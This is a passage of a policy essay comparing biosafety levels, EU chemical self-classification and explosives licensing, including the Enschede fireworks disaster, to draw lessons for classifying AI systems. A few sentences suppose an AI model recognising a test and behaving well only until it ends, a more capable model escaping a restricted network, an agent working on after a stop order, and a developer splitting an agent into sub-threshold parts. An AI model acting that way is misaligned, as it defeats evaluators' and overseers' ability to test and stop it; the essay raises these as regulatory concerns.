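Everyone agreed that anthrax was hazardous and the error was about whether the hazard was still present, but scientists disagreed about how hazardous modified coronaviruses were. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the Wuhan Institute of Virology did some of its experiments on bat coronaviruses, including modified ones, at level 2. Shi Zhengli, who led the research, said in 2020 that this followed Chinese rules. Ralph Baric, an American virologist who had collaborated with her, criticised the practice because staff infections are more common and oversight is weaker at level 2.

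The case for level 2 was that nobody had shown that most of these viruses could infect people. But some of the experiments were meant to find out whether they could, so the laboratory had to choose its precautions without the information they should have been based on. BMBL's general advice is to choose the stricter precautions when information is lacking, and that seems right here, since an epidemic would do far more harm than an unnecessary level 3 laboratory.

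US reviewers faced a similar problem. From 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services gave extra scrutiny to proposals that could be expected to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". The definition covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. NIH had funded some of the Wuhan experiments through the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance. In 2021, NIH told Congress that these experiments fell outside the definition because the bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans. In one of them, mice with a human receptor became sicker from a modified virus than from the original. By early 2023, the department had reviewed only three projects under the 2017 rules.

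The word "enhanced" also requires a baseline. In 2022, researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The resulting virus killed eight of ten mice. The university argued that it had not enhanced anything, because the early strain had killed every mouse. Critics replied that Omicron had killed none. Both comparisons were accurate, and the rules did not specify which one to use. A law that moves an AI system to a stricter class when an update makes it "harder to control" would have to specify which earlier version to compare it with.

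### US policy since May 2025

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. It would have merged the review of enhanced pathogens with that of other research open to misuse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federally funded research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The White House missed that deadline, as Reason (2025) reported that September, and did not release the new policy until 28 July 2026.

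The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. The outcomes include making a pathogen easier to transmit, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas this policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. Scientists can therefore no longer avoid review by choosing an unlisted organism.

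The drawback is that the policy is vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, thinks it could turn out too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. About half of the 40 projects that the government halted in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects remain suspended until the funding agencies issue their guidance and set up the new reviews. The agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue the guidance.

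Researchers still classify their own work first. They must attest in writing whether a proposal could produce one of the seven outcomes, and their institution must certify the answer. The funding agency then checks it. An independent body reviews the projects that might qualify, and it may also audit up to 25% of the negative attestations each year to look for errors. Dugway had no equivalent of this audit. But the body may choose to audit none, and even at the full rate, a false attestation would have a 75% chance of escaping the audit in a given year. The penalties may help make up for this, since a researcher who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

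### Why the WHO gave up fixed levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) went further than the Americans in relying on case-by-case judgement. The fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in 2020, no longer bases its advice on four biosafety levels. Laboratories instead estimate how likely an accident is and how bad its consequences would be. Most work has to meet only a set of core requirements. Riskier work requires "heightened control measures", which the laboratory selects to fit the risk, and a small amount of work requires maximum containment.

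One reason for the change was that readers of earlier editions had treated the risk group as if it dictated the level. The tuberculosis bacterium, for example, is in Risk Group 3, so an official who matched the numbers would demand a level 3 laboratory for every test. But a rural clinic that examines sputum under a microscope handles small samples and produces little aerosol, so it can work safely with good ventilation and trained staff. A level 3 laboratory needs a ventilation system that many poor countries can't afford to maintain, and once the fans fail, the laboratory may be less safe than a simple room with open windows.

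The new approach made it possible to spend money where it reduces risk most, but it lost a common shorthand. An architect in Brazil and an inspector in Kenya have roughly the same idea of a level 3 laboratory, but "heightened control measures" might mean a ventilated cabinet in one place and a change of working hours in another. An inspector also finds it harder to show that a laboratory has broken a rule it wrote itself. And the approach depends on competent, honest risk assessments by people who usually want the work to go ahead.

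BMBL's sixth edition, published the same year, kept the four levels but put more emphasis on risk assessment, according to Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022). That compromise would suit AI better than the WHO's approach, because few authorities yet have staff who could challenge a developer's assessment. A law could set minimum duties for each class and let an assessment add to these duties but not remove any.

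### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Microbiologists can improve a weak test by using a larger sample or waiting longer for growth, because a pathogen does not respond to being tested. But if an AI model recognises a test and behaves well until it ends, a longer test of the same kind might only produce more good behaviour.

Hazard and containment are also harder to separate for AI, because whether a containment measure works can depend on how capable the model is. A restricted computer network that held last year's model may not hold a more capable successor. In a laboratory, the same inward airflow contains both anthrax and tuberculosis, and bacteria do not learn to get around it. An authority could therefore approve a level 3 laboratory for years at a time, but it would have to reassess an AI system's containment whenever the developer replaced the model.

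## Chemical hazard classification: letting the seller assign the class

Chemical law normally has suppliers classify their own products, much as Dugway certified its own anthrax as dead. In the European Union, suppliers had reported hazard classifications for about 206,000 substances by November 2021, while the authorities' own list had about 4,300 entries. Several suppliers often classify the same substance, so the EU can measure how often they disagree.

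### Classes, categories and cut-offs

The Globally Harmonized System (GHS) is a United Nations scheme for classifying and labelling chemicals. A hazard class is a type of danger, such as flammability, and a category is a degree of it. According to the foreword to the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), the system took more than a decade of work and built on older rules for transporting dangerous goods.

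The categories for acute toxicity have numerical limits. FAO's *Assigning hazard categories* defines acute toxicity as serious harm, including death, after a single or short exposure. Toxicologists usually start from the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The result is the acute toxicity estimate (ATE), and a lower ATE means a stronger poison.

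| Category | ATE if swallowed (mg/kg) | Wording on the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Above 5, up to 50 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Above 50, up to 300 | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Above 300, up to 2,000 | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Above 2,000, up to 5,000 | May be harmful if swallowed |

A substance with an oral LD50 of 300 mg/kg is labelled with a skull and crossbones and one at 301 mg/kg with an exclamation mark, although the difference is too small to measure in any animal experiment.

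The GHS is not binding, so each country chooses which classes and categories to adopt, as Trace One explains in *The eleventh revision of GHS has been published*. By 2021, 83 countries had put some version into practice. The EU left out Category 5, so a liquid with an ATE of 3,000 needs a toxicity warning in some countries but not in France. The EU has also added classes of its own, such as one for chemicals that disrupt hormones. Similar freedom would cause more trouble in a treaty on AI, because an agent running on servers in a country that left out a class could still act in a country that adopted it.

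### Why dilution can change the class

Most chemical products are mixtures. Training slides by UNITAR, the UN's training institute, set out the order of evidence: test data on the whole mixture come first, then data on similar mixtures, and then a calculation from the ingredients. REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of mixtures as acutely toxic* reproduces the EU's version of the calculation:

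100 / ATEmix = sum of (Ci / ATEi)

Here Ci is the percentage of ingredient i in the mixture, and ATEi is that ingredient's estimate. Harmless ingredients such as water add nothing to the sum.

Suppose a cleaning fluid contains 10% of a substance with an ATE of 50, and the rest is water. The sum is 10/50, or 0.2, so the mixture has an ATE of 500 and falls in Category 4. If the manufacturer dilutes the substance to 2%, the sum is 0.04 and the ATE is 2,500, so in the EU the fluid has no class for acute oral toxicity. The cutoff is 2.5%, where the ATE is exactly 2,000.

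The manufacturer has legitimately avoided the warning label, because the class describes how dangerous it is to swallow a given amount of the fluid, and that danger has fallen to a fifth. If people react as the test animals did, the dangerous dose of the pure substance for a 70-kilogram adult is 3.5 grams. That much is contained in 35 grams of the stronger fluid, which is a few mouthfuls, and in 175 grams of the weaker one.

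However, dilution does not reduce the total amount of poison, so a river that receives a whole tanker of the weaker fluid still receives all the poison. The EU uses different rules where an average would mislead. For example, a mixture generally counts as a carcinogen once it contains 0.1% of a known or presumed human carcinogen, no matter how mild the other ingredients are.

If an operator withdraws an AI agent's permission to make payments, the change is similar to diluting the fluid and may justify a lower class. But the hazard is not reduced when a developer splits the agent into ten cooperating parts, each below a threshold.

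The formula also covers ingredients of unknown toxicity. If they make up more than 10% of a mixture, the supplier subtracts their percentage from the 100 on the left-hand side. Suppose the weaker fluid also contains 40% of a solvent that nobody has tested. The calculation becomes 60/ATEmix = 0.04, which gives 1,500 and puts the fluid back in Category 4. This amounts to assuming that the untested part is as poisonous, on average, as the rest. The supplier can get the lighter classification by showing that the solvent is harmless. But if the untested share is 10% or less, it counts as harmless, so the supplier has little reason to investigate.

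### The EU's two tracks

The EU applies the GHS through its regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP). On the first track, self-classification, the manufacturer, importer or user who makes the mixture assigns the class before selling it. The Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance tells companies to collect the available information, judge its reliability and compare it with the criteria. CLP does not require them to run new tests of whether a chemical causes cancer. Manufacturers and importers report their classifications of hazardous substances to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). ECHA publishes these in an inventory without reviewing them, and in 2022 it had no legal power to correct even obvious mistakes.

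The second track is harmonised classification, in which the authorities set a class that binds every supplier. It mainly covers the most serious health hazards, such as cancer and genetic damage, and the active substances in pesticides and biocides. A national authority usually prepares the proposal, but companies sometimes can. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment then has 18 months to give an opinion, and the European Commission decides. Suppliers still classify any hazards that the harmonised entry doesn't cover.

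CLP itself bans nothing, but Kättström, Beronius and colleagues, in *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification*, found 20 EU laws that attach duties to its classes. Carcinogens and substances that damage genes or fertility trigger duties in 19 of them, seven of which contain bans. Most duties apply whether the supplier or the authorities assigned the class. If a supplier honestly reports that a pigment is carcinogenic, a toy maker may therefore have to stop using it. In cosmetics, the ban starts only after the authorities assign a harmonised classification, so anyone who sells the ingredient benefits from delay.

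Santos, Buonsante and colleagues (2022) calculated in *The Need for Speed* that harmonised classification takes over five and a half years, whereas a company can market a chemical about three weeks after registering it. They wrote for a network of environmental campaigners that wants faster controls, but Kättström and colleagues cite a longer period, six to seven years, from ECHA's own reporting.

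The committee almost always meets its 18-month deadline, so most of the time is spent at other stages of the process. But it can handle only about 60 proposals a year, of which about 33 can concern industrial chemicals, according to the European Commission's *Impact assessment* (2022). The number of industrial chemicals that ECHA had identified as needing a harmonised class rose from 25 in 2018 to 178 in October 2021. At 33 a year, the committee would need more than five years to clear that list, even if it stopped growing. Only 11 of the 27 member states had submitted more than one proposal a year on average. The committee members who lead the reviews are national officials, and ECHA does not pay them for this work.

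An AI authority that worked at this speed would often classify a model after its developer had withdrawn it. The authority would need either many more staff or a way to let developers classify their own models first without simply trusting the result.

### How often suppliers disagree

By 2013, suppliers had reported different classifications for about 25% of the substances in the inventory, according to *Classification and Labelling Inventory* (Atlason, 2013), a presentation by an ECHA official. Atlason expected the entries to converge over time. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) records that 78.4% of substances had a single classification in November 2021, so the share with different classifications had fallen only to 21.6%.

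That figure makes agreement look more common than it is. The 21.6% of substances with several classifications accounted for 68.9% of all notifications. They averaged about 12 notifications each, while the others averaged fewer than 1.5. Many of the substances on which suppliers "agree" therefore have only one notification, with no other to compare it against. Matching entries also don't always reflect independent judgement. About a third of notifications come from groups, which average 44 companies each, and ECHA's submission software has suggested existing classifications to newcomers.

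Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because one supplier's product may contain a toxic impurity that a competitor removes, or one supplier may sell a dusty powder and another a solid block. But Atlason also found plain errors, such as missing labelling information and wrong hazard statements. In a 2017 survey for ECHA, 59% of companies that used the inventory had seen several classifications for one substance. The most common explanation, which 28% gave, was that companies had failed to agree, followed by impurities.

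CLP required suppliers of the same substance to "make every effort" to agree on its classification, but did not require them to succeed. In 2013, ECHA opened anonymous online discussion rooms for them. Two years later it contacted about 3,985 companies that had reported 97 substances and invited them to use the rooms. Fewer than 5% did. Notifications fell by almost 1,000, but the number of different classifications did not fall, and ECHA closed the rooms. Companies gain little by persuading competitors to correct their labels, and must pay for new labels and safety documents if they correct their own.

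Even this imperfect check would be weaker for AI. The EU's AI Act also relies on self-assessment for most high-risk systems, but usually only one company provides a given system, so no competitor's entry would expose a doubtful class. An authority could create a similar comparison by asking several operators of the same model, with similar permissions, to classify their deployments separately. It could then inspect first where the classes differ widely, as ECHA has used differing classifications to help set its priorities.

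### Gaps in the registration files

Suppliers can classify only on the data they have. Most of those data come from REACH, the EU regulation that requires companies to register chemicals they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. ECHA checks that a registration is complete before it issues a number, but checks the quality of the studies only later. And 89% of the substances in the inventory came only from CLP notifications and had no REACH registration.

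Files also go out of date. The Food Packaging Forum reports a 2019 finding that 55% of companies had no system for updating their registrations and that 18% had failed to make required updates. Companies that register a chemical jointly may stop contributing once they have access to the market. By the end of 2020, about 1,860 substances of potential concern needed more data, up roughly 20% from a year earlier.

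Santos and colleagues blame much of the authorities' slowness on poor data from industry. They found that officials had assessed the regulatory needs of more than 300 chemicals in 11 years, but that controls had followed for only three of them. This doesn't prove that poor data were the cause, since they also accuse the Commission of delay. The 2020 proposals for harmonised classification provide stronger evidence. For 44% of them, ECHA had already checked whether the registration met the data requirements, which suggests that demanding missing studies often helps reveal hazards.

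The files have improved since then. According to EU Transition Pathways, ECHA's 2026 review found better registrations and compliance checks. However, SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) lists data quality and late updates among the remaining problems.

### Titanium dioxide in court

Letting the authorities assign the class doesn't end the dispute, because a supplier can sue. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, medicines, food and toys. In 2016, the French agency ANSES proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen by inhalation. ECHA's committee preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen. The Commission adopted that category in 2019 for powders in which at least 1% of the particles measure 10 micrometres or less, small enough for people to breathe in. Manufacturers, importers and users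 of the pigment challenged the decision in court.

The dispute was about a study in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling the dust. A rat's lungs can clog if it breathes in enough of almost any dust, and tumours caused by clogging are weak evidence about the pigment. The committee therefore had to estimate how full the lungs had been, and it did so using the density of individual particles. But the particles clump together, and a clump takes up more room than the same weight of separate particles because it contains gaps. The lungs may therefore have been fuller than the committee calculated, which would make the study less reliable.

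In November 2022, the EU's General Court annulled the classification because of a manifest error in assessing the study. It added that the Commission had not shown that the substance had the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, as CLP requires. France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025, the Advocate General, who advises the higher court, recommended overturning the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide*.

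The Court of Justice upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025, but on narrower grounds. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the General Court went too far when it decided for itself whether the density value was appropriate, because that question required a scientific assessment. But the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had not considered every relevant factor. The Court of Justice did not decide the argument about intrinsic properties.

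In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the campaign group foodwatch calls the judgment contradictory and fears that it will encourage more challenges from industry. Bailleux, a legal scholar, criticises the Court for relying on conceptual distinctions that show its reluctance to examine whether the experts had made a manifest error. The distinction is narrow, since a judge can hardly decide that clumping was relevant without some view of the science. An authority can still act on it by recording each factor that could undermine its main evidence and explaining how it dealt with that factor. The ruling does not show that the powder is safe to inhale.

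An AI authority should expect similar lawsuits. If it put an agent in a strict class because the agent kept working for ten minutes after a stop order, the developer might argue that a slow network had delayed the order. The authority would need a record showing that it had checked the network. It should also avoid the word "intrinsic". The classification of titanium dioxide was contentious partly because the alleged hazard depended on the size and quantity of the particles. Controllability depends even more on circumstances, which is another reason to classify deployed systems.

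### What the 2024 revision changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024) amended CLP and addressed the divergent entries. A supplier must now give a reason if it reports a classification that is less or more severe than the most severe one already in the inventory for the same hazard. The reasons become public, as do suppliers' names unless a supplier can justify keeping its name confidential. This makes it easier for suppliers who disagree to find each other. The revision also allows the Commission to start a harmonised classification instead of waiting for a member state to do so.

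In its 2022 assessment, the Commission considered a different rule, under which suppliers would explain any departure from the majority's classification. The enacted rule protects better against under-classification, because a lenient entry doesn't become the standard even if a hundred companies copy it. However, a single mistakenly severe entry can mean that every other supplier has to explain why its classification differs.

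The revised law still doesn't require suppliers to agree on a classification. In its assessment, the Commission assumed each justification for a difference would take five minutes and acknowledged that the task might become a "tick-box exercise". It also noted that a supplier often can't explain a difference without knowing how others reached their results. The revision entered into force in December 2024, with later dates for some provisions, and the EU changed the timetable again in November 2025. The counts of divergent entries date from 2021, before the revision, so they can't show whether it works.

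### Missing data, judgement and interest

The evidence for missing data is the most direct. Companies with no system for keeping up with new studies cannot reliably base their classifications on current ones, and companies that never had a study may leave a hazard unclassified because nobody looked for it. More testing would correct many of these errors, but it would not have settled the titanium dioxide dispute. ANSES and ECHA's committee chose different categories in the same procedure, and the courts later held that the committee had made an error of judgement in weighing a study that everyone could read.

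It is harder to prove that companies report mild classifications out of self-interest. Santos and colleagues accuse the chemical industry of systematic delay and of withholding reliable hazard data, and companies have a clear incentive to do both when a class can trigger a ban. But an entry in the inventory doesn't reveal the company's motive. A company that reports a mild classification may be hiding a study, may never have seen it, or may sell a purer product. Companies also neglect updates for a mixture of reasons, one of which is that collecting the missing data costs money and brings in no sales.

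Researchers could test for self-interest by comparing suppliers' classifications with the harmonised ones that later replaced them. Honest mistakes should include some that are too strict and some that are too lenient, while self-interested ones should tend to be too lenient, especially where a stricter class would trigger a ban. But authorities tend to reclassify substances they already suspect are more hazardous than their labels indicate, so even honest suppliers would appear too lenient. A fairer test would have authorities reclassify a random sample of substances.

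## Explosives licensing: testing the article as packaged

Under chemical law, sellers mostly choose the class themselves, and any correction comes later. In Great Britain, by contrast, a public authority must classify an explosive before anyone may send it by road. The authority considers the hazards of explosives "as packaged for transport", according to *Explosives*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

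The United Nations transport rules put explosives in Class 1 and divide them by what happens when something goes wrong.

| Division | Main danger | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Mass explosion, in which almost the whole load goes off at once | Dynamite, the largest firework shells |
| 1.2 | Flying fragments, but no mass explosion | Some artillery ammunition |
| 1.3 | Fire and strong heat, with little blast | Most professional fireworks |
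| 1.4 | Minor effects, mostly confined to the package | Most consumer fireworks, rifle cartridges |
| 1.5 | Mass explosion, but very hard to set off | Some explosives for quarrying |
| 1.6 | No mass explosion, and extremely hard to set off | A few modern munitions |

A higher number doesn't always mean less danger, since a load in 1.5 can destroy as much as one in 1.1. The letter G after the number marks fireworks and similar articles, and 1.4S means the effects of an accident stay close enough to the package that firefighters can work nearby.

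### How testers assign a division

Under the United Nations test manual (2019), testers first determine whether a substance has explosive properties, and then whether it is too insensitive to belong in Class 1. They also heat, strike and rub the explosive, and drop it from 12 metres, to find out whether it is safe to transport.

Series 6 then separates Divisions 1.1 to 1.4. In the first test, described in APT Research's *UN Recommended Classification Tests*, testers set off a single package to find out whether all its contents explode together. In the second, they set off one package inside a stack and check whether the explosion spreads to its neighbours. In the third, the bonfire test, they burn a pile of packages and look for a mass explosion, dangerous projections, radiant heat, violent burning or any other dangerous effect (United Nations, 1998). A fragment that pierces one of the aluminium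 screens around the fire points to Division 1.2. A fourth test helps decide whether an article qualifies for 1.4S.

Divisions 1.5 and 1.6 have their own tests. The criteria for 1.6 are so demanding that few articles can qualify, which Sharp and Knoblett give as a reason for revising them.

Packaging can change an explosive's hazard classification. Suppose a manufacturer packs detonators in padded trays, each in its own compartment. If one goes off in the stack test and the padding absorbs the blast so that the rest survive, the box may qualify for Division 1.4. If the same detonators are packed loose in a bag and one sets off all the others, the bag belongs in Division 1.1. The UN list has separate entries for these two cases. A manufacturer can therefore get a lower-hazard classification by improving the packaging, as an AI operator might by restricting an agent's permissions.

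The result is valid only for the packaging that the testers used, so the explosive has no valid classification once someone opens the box.

### From the class to the distance

A storage licence limits how much explosive a site may hold and how close it may be to other buildings. For Division 1.1, regulators commonly calculate the distance from a formula:

D = K × W^(1/3)

D is the distance in metres and W is the mass of explosive in kilograms, excluding packaging. K is a constant that depends on how much protection the neighbours need. The UK military code, the Defence OME Safety Regulator's *DSA 03.OME Part 2 (JSP 482)* (2019), normally sets K at 44.4 for buildings of vulnerable construction and for especially large or important ones. This section uses half that value, 22.2, for an ordinary brick house.

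The required distance in metres between an explosives store and a house is 22.2 times the cube root of the explosive's mass in kilograms. A store with 1,000 kg must therefore be 222 metres away, and one with 8,000 kg must be 444 metres away. Eight times as much explosive needs only twice the distance, because the blast spreads out in three dimensions.

An owner with 8,000 kg of explosives might prefer to build eight sheds holding 1,000 kg each and claim the shorter distance. This works only if the sheds are far enough apart, or well enough protected by earth banks, that an explosion in one doesn't set off another. Otherwise they count as a single store.

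The distances are less exact than the formula makes them look. They come from trials, wartime bomb damage and accidents, and they are meant to prevent serious structural damage rather than broken windows. According to the military code, there are also difficulties with the 1.1 tables below 3,500 kg, partly because they are based on blast and have never properly accounted for debris. The 222 metres in the example may therefore be too short, and real tables often add a fixed minimum.

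The formula also suits blast better than fire. Muser and Øiom argue in *Realistic Assessment of Hazard Division 1.3 Events* that regulators should evaluate different divisions by different methods because the explosives react differently. The distances for 8,000 kg vary widely between divisions. The figures below for 1.2 and 1.3 come from two older Canadian tables, the *Quantity-Distance Table for Hazard Division 1.2* and the *Quantity-Distance Table for Hazard Division 1.3*, and are the largest each table gives for this quantity.

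| Division on the label | Distance for 8,000 kg | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 444 m | Formula with K = 22.2 |
| 1.2 | 345 m | Canadian table |
| 1.3 | 130 m | Canadian table |
| 1.4 | A fixed minimum that doesn't grow with the quantity | UK military code |

Suppose that a depot holds 8,000 kg of 1.1 explosives in boxes labelled 1.4, and that the nearest house is 60 metres away. The official who checks the licence application sees the label, finds every document in order, and approves the site. By the formula, 60 metres is enough distance for only about 20 kg of 1.1 explosives, and the depot holds 400 times that amount.

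Even correct labels don't make all sites equally safe. According to the military code, there is no common standard of hazard across the divisions, and a house at the prescribed distance from a 1.2 store often seems to be in more danger than one at the prescribed distance from a 1.1 store. An AI classification could avoid this if the duties of every class were set to leave the same level of risk.

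### Who classifies and who licenses

In Great Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) classifies non-military explosives and a Ministry of Defence committee classifies military ones. An applicant can submit UN test results, compare the product with a similar one that already has a class, or make a documented technical argument. HSE can also recognise a class assigned by a foreign authority. It records the decision and any conditions in a certificate, and the importer or manufacturer must be able to produce a copy on demand.

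Storage comes under separate rules, the Explosives Regulations 2014, which took effect on 1 October of that year and replaced a number of older regulations, according to HSE's *Explosives Regulations 2014*. HSE licenses factories and the largest stores, while local authorities or the police license smaller ones. The regulations sort stored explosives by "hazard type", which depends partly on how they are kept. Fireworks that count as 1.3 on a lorry may count as a mass-explosion hazard once they are unpacked or piled up in a steel container. Government of Canada (2015) guidance likewise allows the expected effect of an explosive to vary with its packaging, the work in progress and the storage conditions.

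In the United States, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation, must approve the class of a new explosive before anyone transports it, usually after an approved laboratory examines it. A separate agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), licenses manufacturers, importers and dealers, and inspects their storage sites.

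For storage, ATF uses three classes instead of the UN divisions: high explosives, which can detonate; low explosives, which burn fast; and blasting agents, which are hard to set off. State rules can use the same classes, and the label again greatly affects what they require. New Jersey's *Table 5.10 High Explosives* requires 200 pounds stored without a protective barricade to be 470 feet from an inhabited building. New Jersey's *Table 5.13 Low Explosives* requires 75 feet for the same weight.

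Many fireworks reach the American market without a full set of tests. PHMSA can approve a display firework without a laboratory examination if it conforms to the *Standard for the Construction, Classification, Approval, and Transportation of Display Fireworks* (2018), written by the industry's trade body, the American Pyrotechnics Association. The standard includes a thermal stability test, but such an approval still depends on the manufacturer honestly reporting what is inside the firework.

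### Enschede, 13 May 2000

SE Fireworks stored and repacked fireworks for professional displays in a residential district of the Dutch city of Enschede. In May 2000, a fire at the site led to explosions that killed 22 people, including four firefighters, and injured about 950, according to Commissie onderzoek vuurwerkramp's *De vuurwerkramp* (2001), the final report of the official inquiry under Marten Oosting. NL Times' *Government cover-up alleged in fireworks disaster that killed 23, injured 950* (2019) puts the deaths at 23. The explosions flattened buildings within 250 metres and destroyed or badly damaged about 500 homes and businesses, according to BARPI's *Explosion of a fireworks warehouse* (2009), an analysis by the French government's office for industrial accidents. The damage came to about €500 million.

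The company's licence allowed about 158.5 tonnes of fireworks if all were in Division 1.4, or a smaller total that included two tonnes of 1.3. The table compares the second option with the inquiry's estimate of the actual stock.

| Division | Licensed (tonnes) | Estimated stock (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 153.7 |
| 1.4 | 136.5 | 16.3 |

SE Fireworks had about 177 tonnes of fireworks in stock, 12% more than the larger of the two limits. Weighing the boxes would have revealed this excess but not the larger error, which was that about 91% of the stock belonged in a more dangerous division than 1.4. The inquiry reconstructed these figures because the stock was gone. The Dutch research institute TNO tested fireworks that SE Fireworks had sold to other companies and a consignment that was on its way to the site that day. The police separately estimated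 the total at just over 170 tonnes.

The small amount of 1.1 fireworks mattered because TNO found that 1.3 fireworks can explode en masse when 1.1 fireworks are among them, and SE Fireworks had stored the two together. The inquiry estimated that more than 40 tonnes could have reacted in this way. Dutch officials assumed that 30% of a firework's weight was explosive, so 40 tonnes of fireworks would contain 12 tonnes of explosive. With K = 22.2, that amount should be about 510 metres from the nearest house, but there were houses right beside the company's site.

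*The fireworks disaster in Enschede Part 2* (Weerheijm, van Wees and colleagues, 2002) describes how a moderate fire developed within an hour into three explosions, each more violent than the last. The fire started in a workshop that held some 900 kg of fireworks, although the licence allowed none there outside working hours. Neighbours called the fire brigade at 15:03. The fire spread to a storage bunker and then to an ordinary shipping container, a type that TNO thought could resist fire for about four minutes. The container exploded shortly after half past three. Some 40 seconds later a row of prefabricated concrete garages full of fireworks exploded, and about a minute after that the central bunkers exploded with the force of four to five tonnes of TNT.

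### Labels that nobody checked

Most of the fireworks came from China, where the factories labelled almost everything 1.4. Experts told the inquiry that they didn't know whether the factories had based these labels on proper tests. Shipping fireworks in a more hazardous class costs more, so exporters had a reason to prefer 1.4. Dutch officials did not check the class of professional fireworks on import, although their counterparts in Britain, Germany and the United States did. After the disaster, ministry inspectors found under-classified fireworks at other Dutch companies too.

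This is good evidence that false labels were widespread, but it doesn't establish that the factories lied. A factory that had never run a bonfire test might have copied the label its competitors used. The inquiry was less forgiving of the owners of SE Fireworks, concluding that they could and should have known that their stock was under-classified, though it could not say for certain whether they did. They had watched these products explode at their own shows, and in June 1998 army specialists who advised the city on safety had told the company that firework shells count as 1.1 once they are out of their packaging. In 2002, a court sentenced the two directors to 15 months in prison.

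The company had also breached its licence. It had placed two containers on the site without permission, and one of them helped enclose a cluttered corner where the fire took hold and firefighters could hardly reach it. When inspectors found four unlicensed containers in 1998, the city licensed them and seven more. The inquiry thought that the fire would not have started, or at least not have escalated, if the company had obeyed its licence on four points, and that the class of the fireworks would then presumably not have mattered. But TNO and several foreign institutes agreed that properly classified 1.4 fireworks could not have caused a disaster of this size. The breaches help explain how the fire spread, but it destroyed a neighbourhood because the fireworks were more dangerous than their labels indicated.

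The licence had also kept the site just outside the EU's rules on major industrial accidents, which applied from 50 tonnes of explosive. On the assumption that explosive made up 30% of the fireworks' weight, 158.5 tonnes of fireworks contained about 48 tonnes of it.

The Dutch government had a warning in 1991, when a fireworks factory exploded at Culemborg. The authorities had calculated the factory's safety distance for Division 1.3. Officials concluded that fireworks needed separate classification procedures for manufacture, assembly and storage. BARPI quotes their advice that the "simple application" of transport results to other operations "must be rejected". Nobody passed the findings on to Enschede, which kept licensing storage by the transport label. An AI authority could repeat this mistake by testing an agent in a closed environment and then accepting the resulting class for a company's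 live network.

After Enschede, the Netherlands required 800 metres between stores of professional fireworks and their neighbours, and more than half of these stores had to close or move. Matthijs Moorkamp of Radboud University, who studied 250,000 pages of documents with colleagues for the Dutch parliament, found that the safety distances had since become smaller "little by little". The team's most urgent recommendation was to reconsider these distances, but the cabinet's formal response did not address it, according to the University of Twente's *Cabinet reaction and media attention for fireworks disaster study* (2024). Regulators who set the duties for a class will face requests to relax them for as long as nothing goes wrong.

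### Better tests and a default table

Enschede also raised doubts about the tests themselves. An EU research project started from the concern that the UN scheme, developed for high explosives and munitions, might not suit fireworks in bulk. According to the project's summary on CORDIS, the EU's research database, the transport class was the only way to estimate the hazard of such stores. The researchers set out to measure how packaged fireworks react in a fire and to reproduce the confinement of a full container. They found that fireworks that normally give off mainly heat, such as fountains and rockets, could explode en masse when packed densely enough, which a bonfire test of a few cartons in the open air may not reveal.

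Testing every product would still be impractical, because manufacturers sell thousands of types and change them often. The UN therefore adopted a default table that assigns each firework a division based on its type, size and contents. A draft reproduced by the Nippon Foundation justifies the table on the grounds that the range of fireworks is very wide and test facilities may be scarce. Series 6 remains the normal method, but an authority can agree to use the table instead.

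The entries for colour shells, the balls that burst into stars high above a display, show how the defaults work. A shell at least 180 millimetres across goes into 1.1. A smaller one goes into 1.3 if flash powder, the most violent ingredient, makes up no more than a quarter of its pyrotechnic composition, and into 1.1 if there is more. A shell can go into 1.4 only if it measures up to 50 millimetres or contains no more than 60 grams of composition, and in either case flash powder must make up no more than 2% of the composition. A manufacturer who thinks the default is too strict can pay for tests.

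The inquiry had called for a harsher rule, under which the Netherlands would treat every untested type as 1.1 until a central body had tested it. That would have given importers a strong reason to submit their products, but an untested box of sparklers would have needed the same safety distance as a box of large shells. The UN table is more practical and could be a model for default classes in AI.

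Its weakness is that some of its criteria are harder to check than others. A customs officer can measure a shell with a ruler, but to check the flash powder has to rely on the manufacturer's figures or send the shell to a laboratory. France has importers reclassify their fireworks on the basis of tests, which an appointed body validates. Joint Research Centre scientists, who advise the European Commission, wrote after Enschede that reliable classification and labelling should get continued attention.

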